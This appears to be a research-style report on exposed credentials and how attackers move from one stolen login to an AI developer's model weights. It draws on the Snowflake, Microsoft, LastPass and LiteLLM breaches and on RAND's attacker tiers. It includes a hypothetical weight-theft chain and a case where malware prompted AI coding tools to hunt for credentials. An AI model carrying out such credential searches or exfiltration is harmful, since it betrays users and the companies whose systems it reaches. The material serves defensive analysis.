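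Most counts of exposed credentials, or "secrets", come from companies that sell tools for finding them and so have a reason to make the problem look big. Scanners also pick up random strings that look like keys, and keys that their owners have already cancelled. To learn whether a key works, someone has to try it on the service that issued it.

GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, published the largest count of exposed credentials in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) provides an academic count for websites.

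| Where they looked | Possible credentials found | Confirmed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Public code added to GitHub in 2025 (GitGuardian) | 28.65 million | No total given |
| Settings files that connect AI models to other tools, in public code, 2025 (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) |
| Companies' own code servers, left open to the internet (GitGuardian) | 57,000 | About 12% |
| Companies' stores of packaged programs, left open to the internet (GitGuardian) | 23,000 | About 15% |
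| 6,943 machines infected by a malicious software package (GitGuardian) | 33,185 | At least 3,760 (11%) |
| Landing pages of about 10 million websites, September 2025 (Demir and colleagues) | About 2 million | 1,748 (0.09%) |

The 0.09 percent is so low because many harmless strings on web pages look like GitHub tokens, and these strings made up about 98 percent of the false leads. OpenAI's keys have a more distinctive format, and 181 of the 1,037 that Demir and colleagues found still worked. Most of the others seem to have been real keys that their owners had cancelled. The researchers tested keys for only 14 services, so those pages contain more working credentials than they found.

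### Code, notebooks and container images

A developer in a hurry may type an API key straight into her code and then publish the code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. If she later deletes the key from the code, it stays in the project's history, where anyone can look it up. Other people's copies of the project, called forks, may keep it too.

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz searched for keys leaked by 50 leading private AI companies. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* describes a deeper search than usual, covering full project histories and deleted forks. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65 percent of the companies had leaked verified secrets, some of which could have exposed training data or private models. Since 65 percent of 50 is 32.5, the percentage is probably of a smaller group, such as the companies with code on GitHub. The percentage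 also doesn't distinguish between companies that leaked one trivial key and companies that leaked access to their models.

Keys exposed in public code can keep working for years. Of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026. These figures exclude keys that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first checked them, although its headline applies the 64 percent to all secrets leaked in 2022. Fewer than one in ten of the keys that worked in January 2025 stopped working over the following year, so owners rarely cancel a key that still works after that long. One reason is that replacing a key means updating every program that uses it, and missing one can break a service.

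AI researchers often work in notebooks, which are documents that hold code together with its results. A notebook can expose a key both in the code and in the saved output, if the researcher printed her settings to check them. A colleague who receives the notebook gets the output along with the code, so deleting the key from the code alone still leaves it exposed. GitGuardian doesn't count notebooks separately from other code.

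A container image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, which may include secrets such as passwords and keys. Developers build images in layers, so an attacker can still read a file from an earlier layer after it is deleted in a later one. GitGuardian found a secret in 18 percent of the images it scanned on open servers. Of the cloud credentials in images, 60 percent worked, compared with 47 percent of those on open code servers. This may be because live services are more likely to depend on the keys in images and would fail if those keys didn't work. Some companies closed their open servers within weeks but left the credentials valid.

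### Private code, chats and tickets

Developers are less careful with code they expect only colleagues to see. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories and in 5.6 percent of public ones. The internal figure presumably comes from GitGuardian's customers, which may not be typical companies.

Employees also paste credentials into chat messages and support tickets, often because something has broken and a colleague needs access to fix it. In 2025, 28 percent of the internal leaks that GitGuardian recorded were only in chat, ticket and document systems, and another 4 percent were in both those systems and code. Using its own scoring system, GitGuardian rated 56.7 percent of the leaks found only in those systems as critical, compared with 43.7 percent of those found only in code. Internal credentials also tend to stay in use after their owners should have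 replaced them. Such overdue credentials made up 60.4 percent of the problems that GitGuardian's product for managing machine credentials flagged among its customers.

An outsider normally needs a first login to read any of this. But a single break-in can also expose a company's clients if the company holds their credentials. In October 2025 the criminal group Crimson Collective copied 570 gigabytes of data from a code server that the software company Red Hat used for consulting work. The files included API keys, database passwords and network settings, and the theft affected about 800 client organisations. The group said it had used the credentials to enter clients' systems.

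### Websites and training datasets

Part of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Before publishing a site, developers often use a tool that combines many files into a few, and a wrong setting can put a private server key into those files. Demir and colleagues found that 84 percent of exposures were in JavaScript, the main language for browser code, and 62 percent of those were in combined files. A scan of the original source code can miss such a key because the tool adds it only when building the site.

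The 119 working GitHub tokens found on these pages gave access to 9,720 code repositories, including 4,270 private ones, with permission to change the code in all of them. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. Twenty tokens could also be used to publish software packages.

Demir and colleagues checked old copies of the same pages and found that the keys had been online for 12 months on average, and some for the full five years they could check. A typical leaked key probably stays online for less time, because a search on a single day is more likely to catch a key that stays up for years than one that stays up for a week. But the keys they found were still online, so their total time online will be longer than the time measured.

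The researchers then warned the owners by email. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865. About six months after the warning, 660 still worked. Many owners had evidently taken the key off the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied the page could still use the key.

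Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models, makes such copies on a huge scale. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, another company that sells secret detection, searched the December 2024 archive for keys. The search found 11,908 working credentials, according to the technology news site The Stack. The archive had 2.67 billion pages, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*, so there was about one working credential for every 224,000 pages. Despite the title of Leon's report, the search covered Common Crawl and not DeepSeek's own training data, which is private.

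Demir and colleagues think the Truffle count probably overstates the danger because it includes keys that their owners meant to be public. They also say the count misses most of the keys that appear only when a browser runs the page. Leon mainly worries that models trained on these pages will learn to write keys into code. The archive also gives attackers a convenient place to search, and it may still hold keys that the original sites have removed.

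### Why AI development produces so many

An AI application often relies on several hosted services, such as a language model, a search engine, a database and a tool for tracking experiments. Each service needs its own key, and a developer trying out an idea may paste all the keys into one file. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. Leaks of credentials for the services that support a model grew about five times as fast as leaks of credentials for the companies that make the models.

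GitHub automatically blocks many common types of key before a developer can publish them, but it takes time to add new companies' keys. GitGuardian found 113,000 exposed keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025. Developers' inexperience probably contributes to these leaks too. According to GitGuardian, 54 percent of developers active on GitHub in 2025 had published their first code that year.

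These figures don't show that AI has made developers more careless overall. AI services account for less than 5 percent of the secrets GitGuardian found. The total number of secrets rose by 34 percent, but developers published 43 percent more changes, so secrets per change fell slightly. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services in 2025, so some of the 81 percent increase may reflect better detection.

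AI agents add to the problem because they need credentials to act for their users. An agent that edits code, searches documents and queries a database may hold a key for each. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Official set-up guides often tell users to put the key in the settings file, which users may then publish with the rest of their project. Many of the 24,008 keys in the table probably became public this way. In early 2026 GitGuardian also found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

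Coding agents can also leak keys in the code they help write. In 2025, 3.2 percent of the published changes that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all changes. But the Claude Code changes were about twice as long for much of the year, so each had more places where a secret could slip in. The leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without Claude Code.

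Keys can also end up in logs. LiteLLM is a free program that lets a company send requests to many AI services through one gateway, so it often holds keys for all of them. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a bug that could copy users' API keys into logs in plain text. Administrators and anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could then read the keys.

### Infostealer logs and the Snowflake thefts

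Attackers can also buy credentials from criminals who have collected them with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a device. People often install an infostealer by accident, for instance with pirated software. The criminals bundle what they take from each device into a "log" and sell it on a market where buyers can search for logs that include a particular company's login page. An attacker targeting an AI company may therefore be able to buy an employee's credentials without having to infect the employee's device.

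Infostealer logs can be cheap. On Genesis Market, which police shut down in April 2023, access to one infected device's data cost between $0.70 and several hundred dollars, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Logs are also plentiful. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with a single infostealer, Lumma, between March and May 2025. Group-IB, a company that sells monitoring of criminal markets, reported in 2023 finding ChatGPT logins in the logs of 101,134 devices. The logins were for customers' accounts, but those accounts' chat histories may include company code or plans.

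The passwords in a log usually stay valid longer than the session tokens. In 2024, attackers used old passwords like these to get into the accounts of many customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attackers had logged in with customers' own usernames and passwords, and found no evidence that they had breached Snowflake itself.

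Infostealers had copied some of the passwords as early as November 2020. At least 79.7 percent of the accounts the attackers used had credentials known to have leaked before. Some of the credentials came from contractors who used the same laptop for work, games and pirated software. A contractor with several clients could expose all of them at once.

The affected accounts had no MFA, which Snowflake did not require at the time, and the customers had not restricted logins to trusted networks. The attackers needed neither a software flaw nor the resources of a state. They copied large amounts of data, demanded money from the owners and offered some of it for sale. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. The data stolen from AT&T included six months of call and text records covering nearly all its mobile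 customers. American prosecutors later charged two men over the thefts.

### Software packages that collect credentials

Developers build programs largely from packages, ready-made components that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package can run code on the developer's machine as soon as she installs it. An attacker who alters a popular package can therefore collect credentials from thousands of machines at once, including credentials for publishing other packages.

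In August 2025, attackers added malware to Nx, a popular software build tool. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, the malware prompted AI coding tools on victims' machines to search for credentials, then published what it found under the victims' GitHub accounts. The altered versions were available for only five hours and 20 minutes, but attackers later used the stolen tokens to make victims' private code public.

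The table's data on infected machines comes from a later npm attack, Shai-Hulud 2. About 59 percent of the machines were shared servers that build and test software automatically, and 5 percent held more than 100 secrets. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would not have protected the secret.

In March 2026 TeamPCP, the group that hijacked security scanners, used credentials from one compromised project to enter the next. The first was Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that Aqua believes the attacker may have stolen the new ones with a token that still worked. TeamPCP compromised Trivy itself on 19 March.

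LiteLLM's maintainers traced their breach to Trivy, a scanner used in the system that built their releases (*Security Update*, 2026). The attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM and released two altered versions on 24 March. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware took data including server keys, cloud tokens and configuration files. The malware in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Three days later, the same group altered telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

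The altered versions of LiteLLM were available for two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), from LiteLLM's maintainers, gives a figure of about 40 minutes. PyPI is the more reliable source because it hosts the files. It counted more than 119,000 downloads and estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

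In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link to a domain does not prove that the thieves had a working credential for that company. In May other attackers had used the same approach in an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud, which altered more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the French AI company Mistral.

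LiteLLM had strengthened its release system after March, but in October attackers got in again, this time through an exposed key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the maintainers' final analysis, which corrected parts of their first account. On 27 May a team member published a settings file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

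On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the system. The attacker found a GitHub token there that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account and gave access to all its code, and used that access to steal tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had recently relaxed a rule that required approval from one particular device, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a malicious release on 21 October and the other's to approve it.

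PyPI removed the release after less than two hours, but by then it had about 49,000 downloads, according to Wiz. The malware looked for login files from AI coding tools, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and for the keys to AI services that LiteLLM gateways store. Within about four and a half hours of the attack, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to.

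## How does one stolen credential lead on to a model or its weights?

The first credential an attacker gets usually belongs to whoever was easiest to trick or left a key in the wrong place. That person rarely has permission to read a model's weights, so the attacker uses the first login, or foothold, to look for credentials with broader access. RAND calls this expanding illegitimate access, and it can make even a forgotten test account a danger to the whole company.

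### How attackers get from one account to the next

Attackers expand their access in two ways. Privilege escalation gives them greater permissions, for example by turning an ordinary employee's access into an administrator's. Lateral movement takes them to other computers or services, often with no more permission than before. Attackers may need both in a long intrusion, because they may have to search several machines before finding one that holds an administrator's credentials.

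A first login often lets an attacker search private code, chats and support tickets, some of which contain more credentials. Other credentials are in a computer's memory, which stores proof that a user has logged in so that she doesn't have to keep entering her password. Anyone who controls the computer can copy that proof. If an administrator has logged in to repair a minor server, an attacker who takes over that server may get the administrator's credentials too.

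According to RAND, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands casino company, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. NotPetya, malware that destroyed data around the world in 2017, automated this method by copying passwords from one machine's memory and using them to enter others.

Some accounts can also grant permissions, so an attacker who takes one over can give their own account the permissions it lacks. Access can pass from one company to another, too. In the breach of the retailer Target, attackers got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network to get closer to customers' data.

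Attackers can also gain permissions by exploiting a software flaw. RAND puts such flaws in a separate category because attackers can use them to defeat the access controls without a valid credential. Attackers use whichever method works, and the LastPass thefts described below combined stolen credentials with a software flaw.

### Microsoft: from a test account to executives' mail

In late November 2023, a Russian hacking group guessed the password of an account without MFA in an old Microsoft test environment. Before Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, the group had copied emails and attachments from members of the company's senior leadership team. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the theft a week later. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

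Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains how the group got from the test account to the mailboxes. The group used password spraying on a few accounts, with few attempts on each, and sent its traffic through home internet connections so the logins looked ordinary.

The group used the test account to find and take over an old test application, a program with its own permissions, like the tool that victims approved in the Salesforce thefts. The application was only for testing, but it had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate environment, which made an otherwise worthless account valuable.

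The group then created more applications, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that let them open employees' mailboxes. It then used the new applications to log in to the mail service and collect the messages. The executives' passwords and MFA didn't prevent this, because the applications had permission to open the mailboxes directly.

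Microsoft warns that attackers can also use new applications like these to keep their access after losing the account they started with. Resetting the test account's password would therefore not have been enough to remove the group.

Midnight Blizzard opened a very small percentage of Microsoft's mailboxes, including those of cybersecurity and legal staff. It was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft said the attack did not result from a flaw in its products, and that it had found no evidence of access to source code or AI systems.

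In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain more access, and had got into some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained passwords, keys or other secrets, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group also increased some parts of its attack, such as password spraying, as much as tenfold in February. The update did not mention AI systems, so there is no public evidence that the group reached a model.

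Microsoft says its current rules would require MFA if the same team set up the test environment today. MFA would probably have stopped the attacker from logging in with a guessed password, but the test application would still have had excessive permissions. An attacker who got into the test environment another way, such as with a stolen session token, could have used those permissions.

### LastPass: from two engineers' computers to the backups

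LastPass sells a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022 an attacker copied the backups of its customer database. The fullest account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud, and reading them required both an access key for the storage and an encryption key for the data. LastPass stored the encryption key with its source code, but in encrypted form, so someone who stole the source code would still need a third key to decrypt the encryption key. Only four senior engineers had that third key, which they kept in their work vaults.

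The attacker first took over a LastPass software developer's company laptop. Investigators never established how, partly because the attacker had covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled system upgrade coincided with the intrusion. After the developer logged in and passed MFA, the attacker used that login to enter LastPass's development environment. The attacker stole 14 of about 200 source code repositories, some of which contained unencrypted credentials. The stolen code also included the encrypted backup key.

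On 11 August 2022, an attempt to run commands that the developer's account had no permission to use triggered an alert. LastPass investigated, replaced the unencrypted credentials and later rebuilt the whole development environment. It also replaced the storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. But it did not think the encrypted backup key was in danger, because the key to decrypt it was stored elsewhere.

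By then an attacker was already on the home computer of one of the four senior engineers. The computer ran a version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music, that had a known flaw. RAND notes that a patch had been available for more than two years. On 12 August, one day after the alert, the attacker used the flaw to install malware that recorded what the engineer typed, including the master password to a LastPass vault.

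The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, which was common practice at LastPass, so one master password opened both. According to the ICO, the attacker got past MFA with a cookie copied from a device that LastPass trusted. The malware captured the password after the engineer had completed MFA, according to a LastPass document quoted in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*.

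The work vault held both the storage access key and the decryption key. With these and the encrypted key from the source code, the attacker had everything needed to open the backups. OIPC Alberta's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy commissioner, quotes LastPass as saying the vault also held keys to other cloud storage and some critical database backups.

Amazon's records show that the attacker began copying the backups on 19 August, the day after LastPass finished replacing the access keys. The attacker must therefore have obtained a new key, presumably from the same vault. Replacing stolen keys does little good if the attacker can read where the new ones are stored.

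The copying continued until 22 September. On 15 October, more than three weeks later, another alert about unusual activity went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company. The security team did not learn of it for 18 days, but even an immediate response would have been too late to stop the copying.

In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), says the attacker used information from the developer's laptop to choose the later target. That is plausible, since internal documents could have revealed who had the decryption key. But the ICO says it has no evidence confirming that one person or group carried out both thefts.

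Encryption protected the stolen data only where the attacker did not also get the key. Customers' saved passwords stayed encrypted because decrypting them required each customer's master password, which LastPass did not store. The company had also encrypted a database with information about customers' MFA, but Toubba says the attacker stole the key. An AI developer's position is more like LastPass's with the MFA database, because the developer has to decrypt the weights to run its model and so must keep the key somewhere its own systems can reach.

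### Why emergency accounts are so valuable

Four people held the decryption key, presumably so that someone could restore the backups if the main systems failed. Other companies give a few people "break glass" access for similar reasons. RAND is particularly concerned about such access because it bypasses many defences and often reaches material that is hard to get to otherwise.

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, accepts logins only from certain machines and requires a second employee to approve any copying. An attacker would normally have to defeat all three defences. But an emergency account may have to work when the approver is asleep and the approved machines are offline, so the company may exempt it from both rules and give it the encryption key. An attacker who steals that account's credentials can bypass all three defences. Adding a fourth would not help if the emergency account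 could bypass that too.

These accounts may also get less protection than the normal login. RAND warns that companies often neglect other ways to gain access, such as the process for a lost security key or an administrator's power to open someone else's account.

The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of tricking each person, the chance of tricking at least one is about 10 percent with ten people and 40 percent with 50. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

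RAND's benchmark for its highest security level would remove the emergency route by barring any alternative way to retrieve encryption keys. A company that lost its keys would then also lose whatever they protected. Some developers might consider that a bigger risk than theft if the model cost $100 million to train.

RAND's concern about emergency access draws on expert interviews, and RAND gives no example of anyone using such access to steal weights. The LastPass breach is a close parallel, though, because one engineer's vault held both keys missing from the stolen source code.

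### A hypothetical chain at an AI developer

Suppose malware on an engineer's personal laptop copies the session token for her work account. The attacker uses it to continue her session inside the company's systems. Her account can't read the weights, but it can open internal documents through single sign-on. The attacker searches these documents to find out where the company stores its models and which programs use them.

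The attacker finds a key in an old support ticket. It belongs to a service account that runs tests on new models. If the account can read the weight files, the attacker can open the weight store. If it can only send questions to the model, the attacker has to find another account. Once able to read the weights, the attacker still has to copy them to a computer outside the company before anyone notices.

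The chances in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They do not come from any measurement of an AI company.

| Step | Chance of success if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Get a foothold with the engineer's session | 0.7 | 70% |
| Escalate by finding and using the service account | 0.5 | 35% |
| Get access to the weights | 0.2 | 7% |
| Transfer the weights out unnoticed | 0.3 | 2.1% |

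The attacker will probably get in, but the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2 percent.

The result is sensitive to the guesses. If the chance at each of the four steps were 0.1 higher, the result would be 5.8 percent, and if each were 0.1 lower, it would be 0.5 percent, a roughly twelvefold difference.

The chance assigned to each step should also reflect what the attacker's earlier successes imply about the company. Suppose half of all AI companies are careless, and an attacker has a 0.8 chance of escalating and then a 0.35 chance of reaching the weights. At the other half, which are careful, the chances are 0.2 and 0.05. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the same as in the table. But an attacker who manages to escalate is probably inside a careless company, where the next step is easier too. The average chance of completing the whole chain is then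 about 3 percent, and multiplying the averages for each step would give too low a figure.

Retrying a step raises the total chance of success by a larger factor when the step is less likely to succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p × (2 − p), so the second attempt multiplies the total by 2 − p. A second attempt at getting a foothold multiplies the total by 1.3, to 2.7 percent, while a second attempt at opening the weight store multiplies it by 1.8, to 3.8 percent. Five attempts at the weight store, for example through five different service accounts, raise the total to 7.1 percent.

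These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. If half of the failed attempts on the weight store alerted the company and ended the intrusion, allowing a second attempt would raise the total only to 2.9 percent. The transfer is even harder to retry, because the company would probably shut the attacker out after noticing it.

An emergency account changes the result much more, because it can skip both the escalation and the weight store's normal controls. If the attacker's first credential belonged to such an account, only the foothold and the transfer would remain, and the total would be 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent, which is ten times the original figure.

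However, the attacker is unlikely to have a 70 percent chance of getting one of a few well-chosen accounts. The ordinary route gives the attacker a 7 percent chance of getting access to the weights, so targeting emergency accounts is better only if the chance of getting one is higher than that. If five people hold such accounts and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of tricking each, the chance of getting one is about 5 percent, and the ordinary route is slightly better. With ten holders, the chance is about 10 percent, and the emergency route is better.

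An attacker can also try both routes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gives access to the weights is about 12 percent, and the chance of stealing them is 3.5 percent. A forgotten copy of the weights would add another route. RAND's examples are backups, files left over from training and a researcher's temporary copy, any of which may be less protected than the main copy. The attackers in both real cases exploited similar neglect. Midnight Blizzard entered through a test environment, and the LastPass attacker copied backups without touching the systems that served customers.

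The 2 percent is also the chance that a single operation succeeds. An attacker who mounted 33 independent operations, each with that chance, would have about an even chance of at least one success. Operations against the same company are not fully independent, because the company has a reason to improve its defences after each one it detects. But several attackers may target the company at once, and one attacker may target several companies.

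### How much the thief has to take away

The transfer step matters for weights because they are so large. RAND estimates that the most advanced models took up terabytes in 2024 and expects them to grow. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Other targets are much smaller, and the table gives illustrative sizes.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
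|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message explaining a research idea | 10 kilobytes | Less than a second | Less than a second | Less than a second |
| A collection of source code | 1 gigabyte | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | Less than a second |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

An API key requires even less copying than the message, and it lets the thief use a hosted model immediately. In the hypothetical chain, an attacker whose first credential was a suitable API key would have succeeded at the first step. But the attacker loses this access when the owner cancels the key.

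A research idea is much easier to steal than the weights. If the engineer's account can already open the document that explains it, the chance of getting the idea is close to the 70 percent chance of getting a foothold. If the attacker has to escalate privileges first, the chance is about 35 percent, still 17 times the chance of stealing the weights. Transferring the document hardly reduces either figure, because nobody is likely to notice a few kilobytes leaving the network. The attacker could also read the idea on the screen and remember it. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize.

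The size of the weights gives the developer more time to notice a theft, but how much time depends on the connection. On a fast link from a data centre, a terabyte could be copied out in minutes unless the developer limits transfers. An attacker may prefer to go slowly so that the copying blends in with normal traffic. The LastPass attacker copied backups over 34 days without anyone stopping it. Copying a terabyte at a steady rate over the same period would take only about 2.7 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections can send.

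A slow transfer is risky for the attacker, who has to keep both the stolen access and the outgoing connection working for weeks. If the company cuts the attacker off halfway, the attacker has only part of the weights and can't run the complete model. A partial copy of a folder of research notes, though, may still contain the idea the attacker wanted.

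## Which methods are likely to work for which attackers?

An amateur and an intelligence service can both send a phishing email, guess a password or look for keys in public code, but the intelligence service is more likely to succeed and better able to use what it gets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that describes the 38 attack vectors, sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and gives rough estimates of how likely each tier is to succeed with each vector.

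### The five tiers

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure, such as servers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
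| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

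The tiers classify operations rather than the groups that run them. A skilled hacker who sends the same crude lure to everyone is running an OC1 operation, and a well-known gang may run only an OC2 operation against a target it doesn't much care about. The Midnight Blizzard intrusion at Microsoft, run by a Russian intelligence service, was probably an OC4 operation, even though it began with a guessed password.

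According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, the second-highest tier, but the top tier, OC5, covers only the handful they consider most important. Their 2024 study cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An AI company is therefore much more likely to face an OC4 operation than an OC5 one, unless a state considers its models among the most valuable targets in the world.

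OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, such as a senior researcher who has far less money and hacking skill than a gang but already has access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending against either costs about the same. As a result, a high OC3 score could reflect what either ten outside criminals or one employee can do.

### How the methods score

The table gives Nevo and colleagues' scores, from 1 to 5, for the four credential methods and three alternatives. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

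| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access from a foothold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *Attacking software that the owner hasn't updated* | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Finding and exploiting a single unknown flaw* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
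| *Bribing or persuading someone to cooperate* | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

None of the 38 vectors outscores social engineering in any tier. For criminal gangs and insiders, only social engineering and expanding access score 5. Only ten vectors score above 1 for amateurs, and they include all four credential methods.

The social engineering scores fit the arithmetic of phishing. In the earlier example, where each employee has a 1 percent chance of giving up a credential, an attacker who emails 69 people has about an even chance of getting one, which is the middle of the amateur's range. Emailing 161 people raises the chance to just over the 80 percent needed for a 5. An attacker could therefore move from a 3 to a 5 by emailing more people, without writing better emails. The comparison is loose, though, because the scores count only credentials that help the attacker get closer to the weights.

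Exposed credentials score the same for OC1 and OC2. That makes sense if success depends mainly on whether the company has leaked a useful key, since even a professional can't find a key that was never leaked. Better-funded attackers can search more places for longer, buy more stolen data and use keys that an amateur wouldn't recognise as valuable.

Skill matters more once the attacker is inside. The score for expanding access rises from 2 for amateurs to 5 for OC3, the largest increase of the four methods. An amateur with an employee's login still has to understand an unfamiliar network, find credentials that give access to more of it, and avoid setting off alarms. Insiders, who already know the network, may also contribute to the OC3 score.

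Password guessing scores lowest of the four methods in every tier except OC1, where it ties with expanding access. It scores only 4 even for the strongest states, probably because spending more doesn't get an attacker past a long random password or a strict limit on login attempts.

### Software flaws and bribery

An attacker who finds credential theft difficult may choose another method. Attacking software that the owner hasn't updated is almost as promising as social engineering, and the scores differ only for OC3. These attacks use publicly known flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, so the attacker needs only a victim who hasn't installed the fix. A company can close this route by updating promptly, but it has no comparable fix for the trust that social engineering exploits.

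Zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, are much harder for weak attackers to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that a zero-day sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the software. The cheapest would use the entire budget of an OC2 operation, while an OC3 operation could afford several of the cheaper ones. A zero-day can also stay useful for a long time. The same study cites a 2017 RAND estimate that 6.9 years pass on average between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure.

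For OC4 and OC5, a zero-day scores the same as social engineering, so a state that can do either may choose by cost and the risk of discovery. An employee who reports a phishing email may alert the security team, but using a zero-day risks revealing it to defenders, and the software's maker can then fix it for all users. States that already have teams and tools pay little extra for each new attack, so Nevo and colleagues warn against predicting what these states will do from the full price of developing an attack.

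Bribery's score rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, the largest jump between neighbouring tiers in the study, matched only by extortion. Money is probably only part of the reason, since $10,000 might tempt a badly paid contractor. Unlike phishing, bribery also requires the attacker to reveal what they want to someone who could report them, and a lone hacker has less protection than a gang or an intelligence service if that happens.

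Bribery can give an attacker more than a phished password can, because a bribed employee can supply the second factor for MFA, explain how the systems work or copy the files. That may make bribery attractive to a state even where social engineering scores higher. But the bribery scores are less certain than the credential scores, because the experts disagreed more about methods that rely on recruiting people.

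### What a score measures

Nevo and colleagues count an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if much remains to be done, so their scores are not the chances of stealing a model. Their example of a failure is exploiting a flaw that lets the attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions. By the same test, phishing a password that opens only the canteen's ordering page would fail, while phishing one that opens internal documents describing the weight store would probably succeed.

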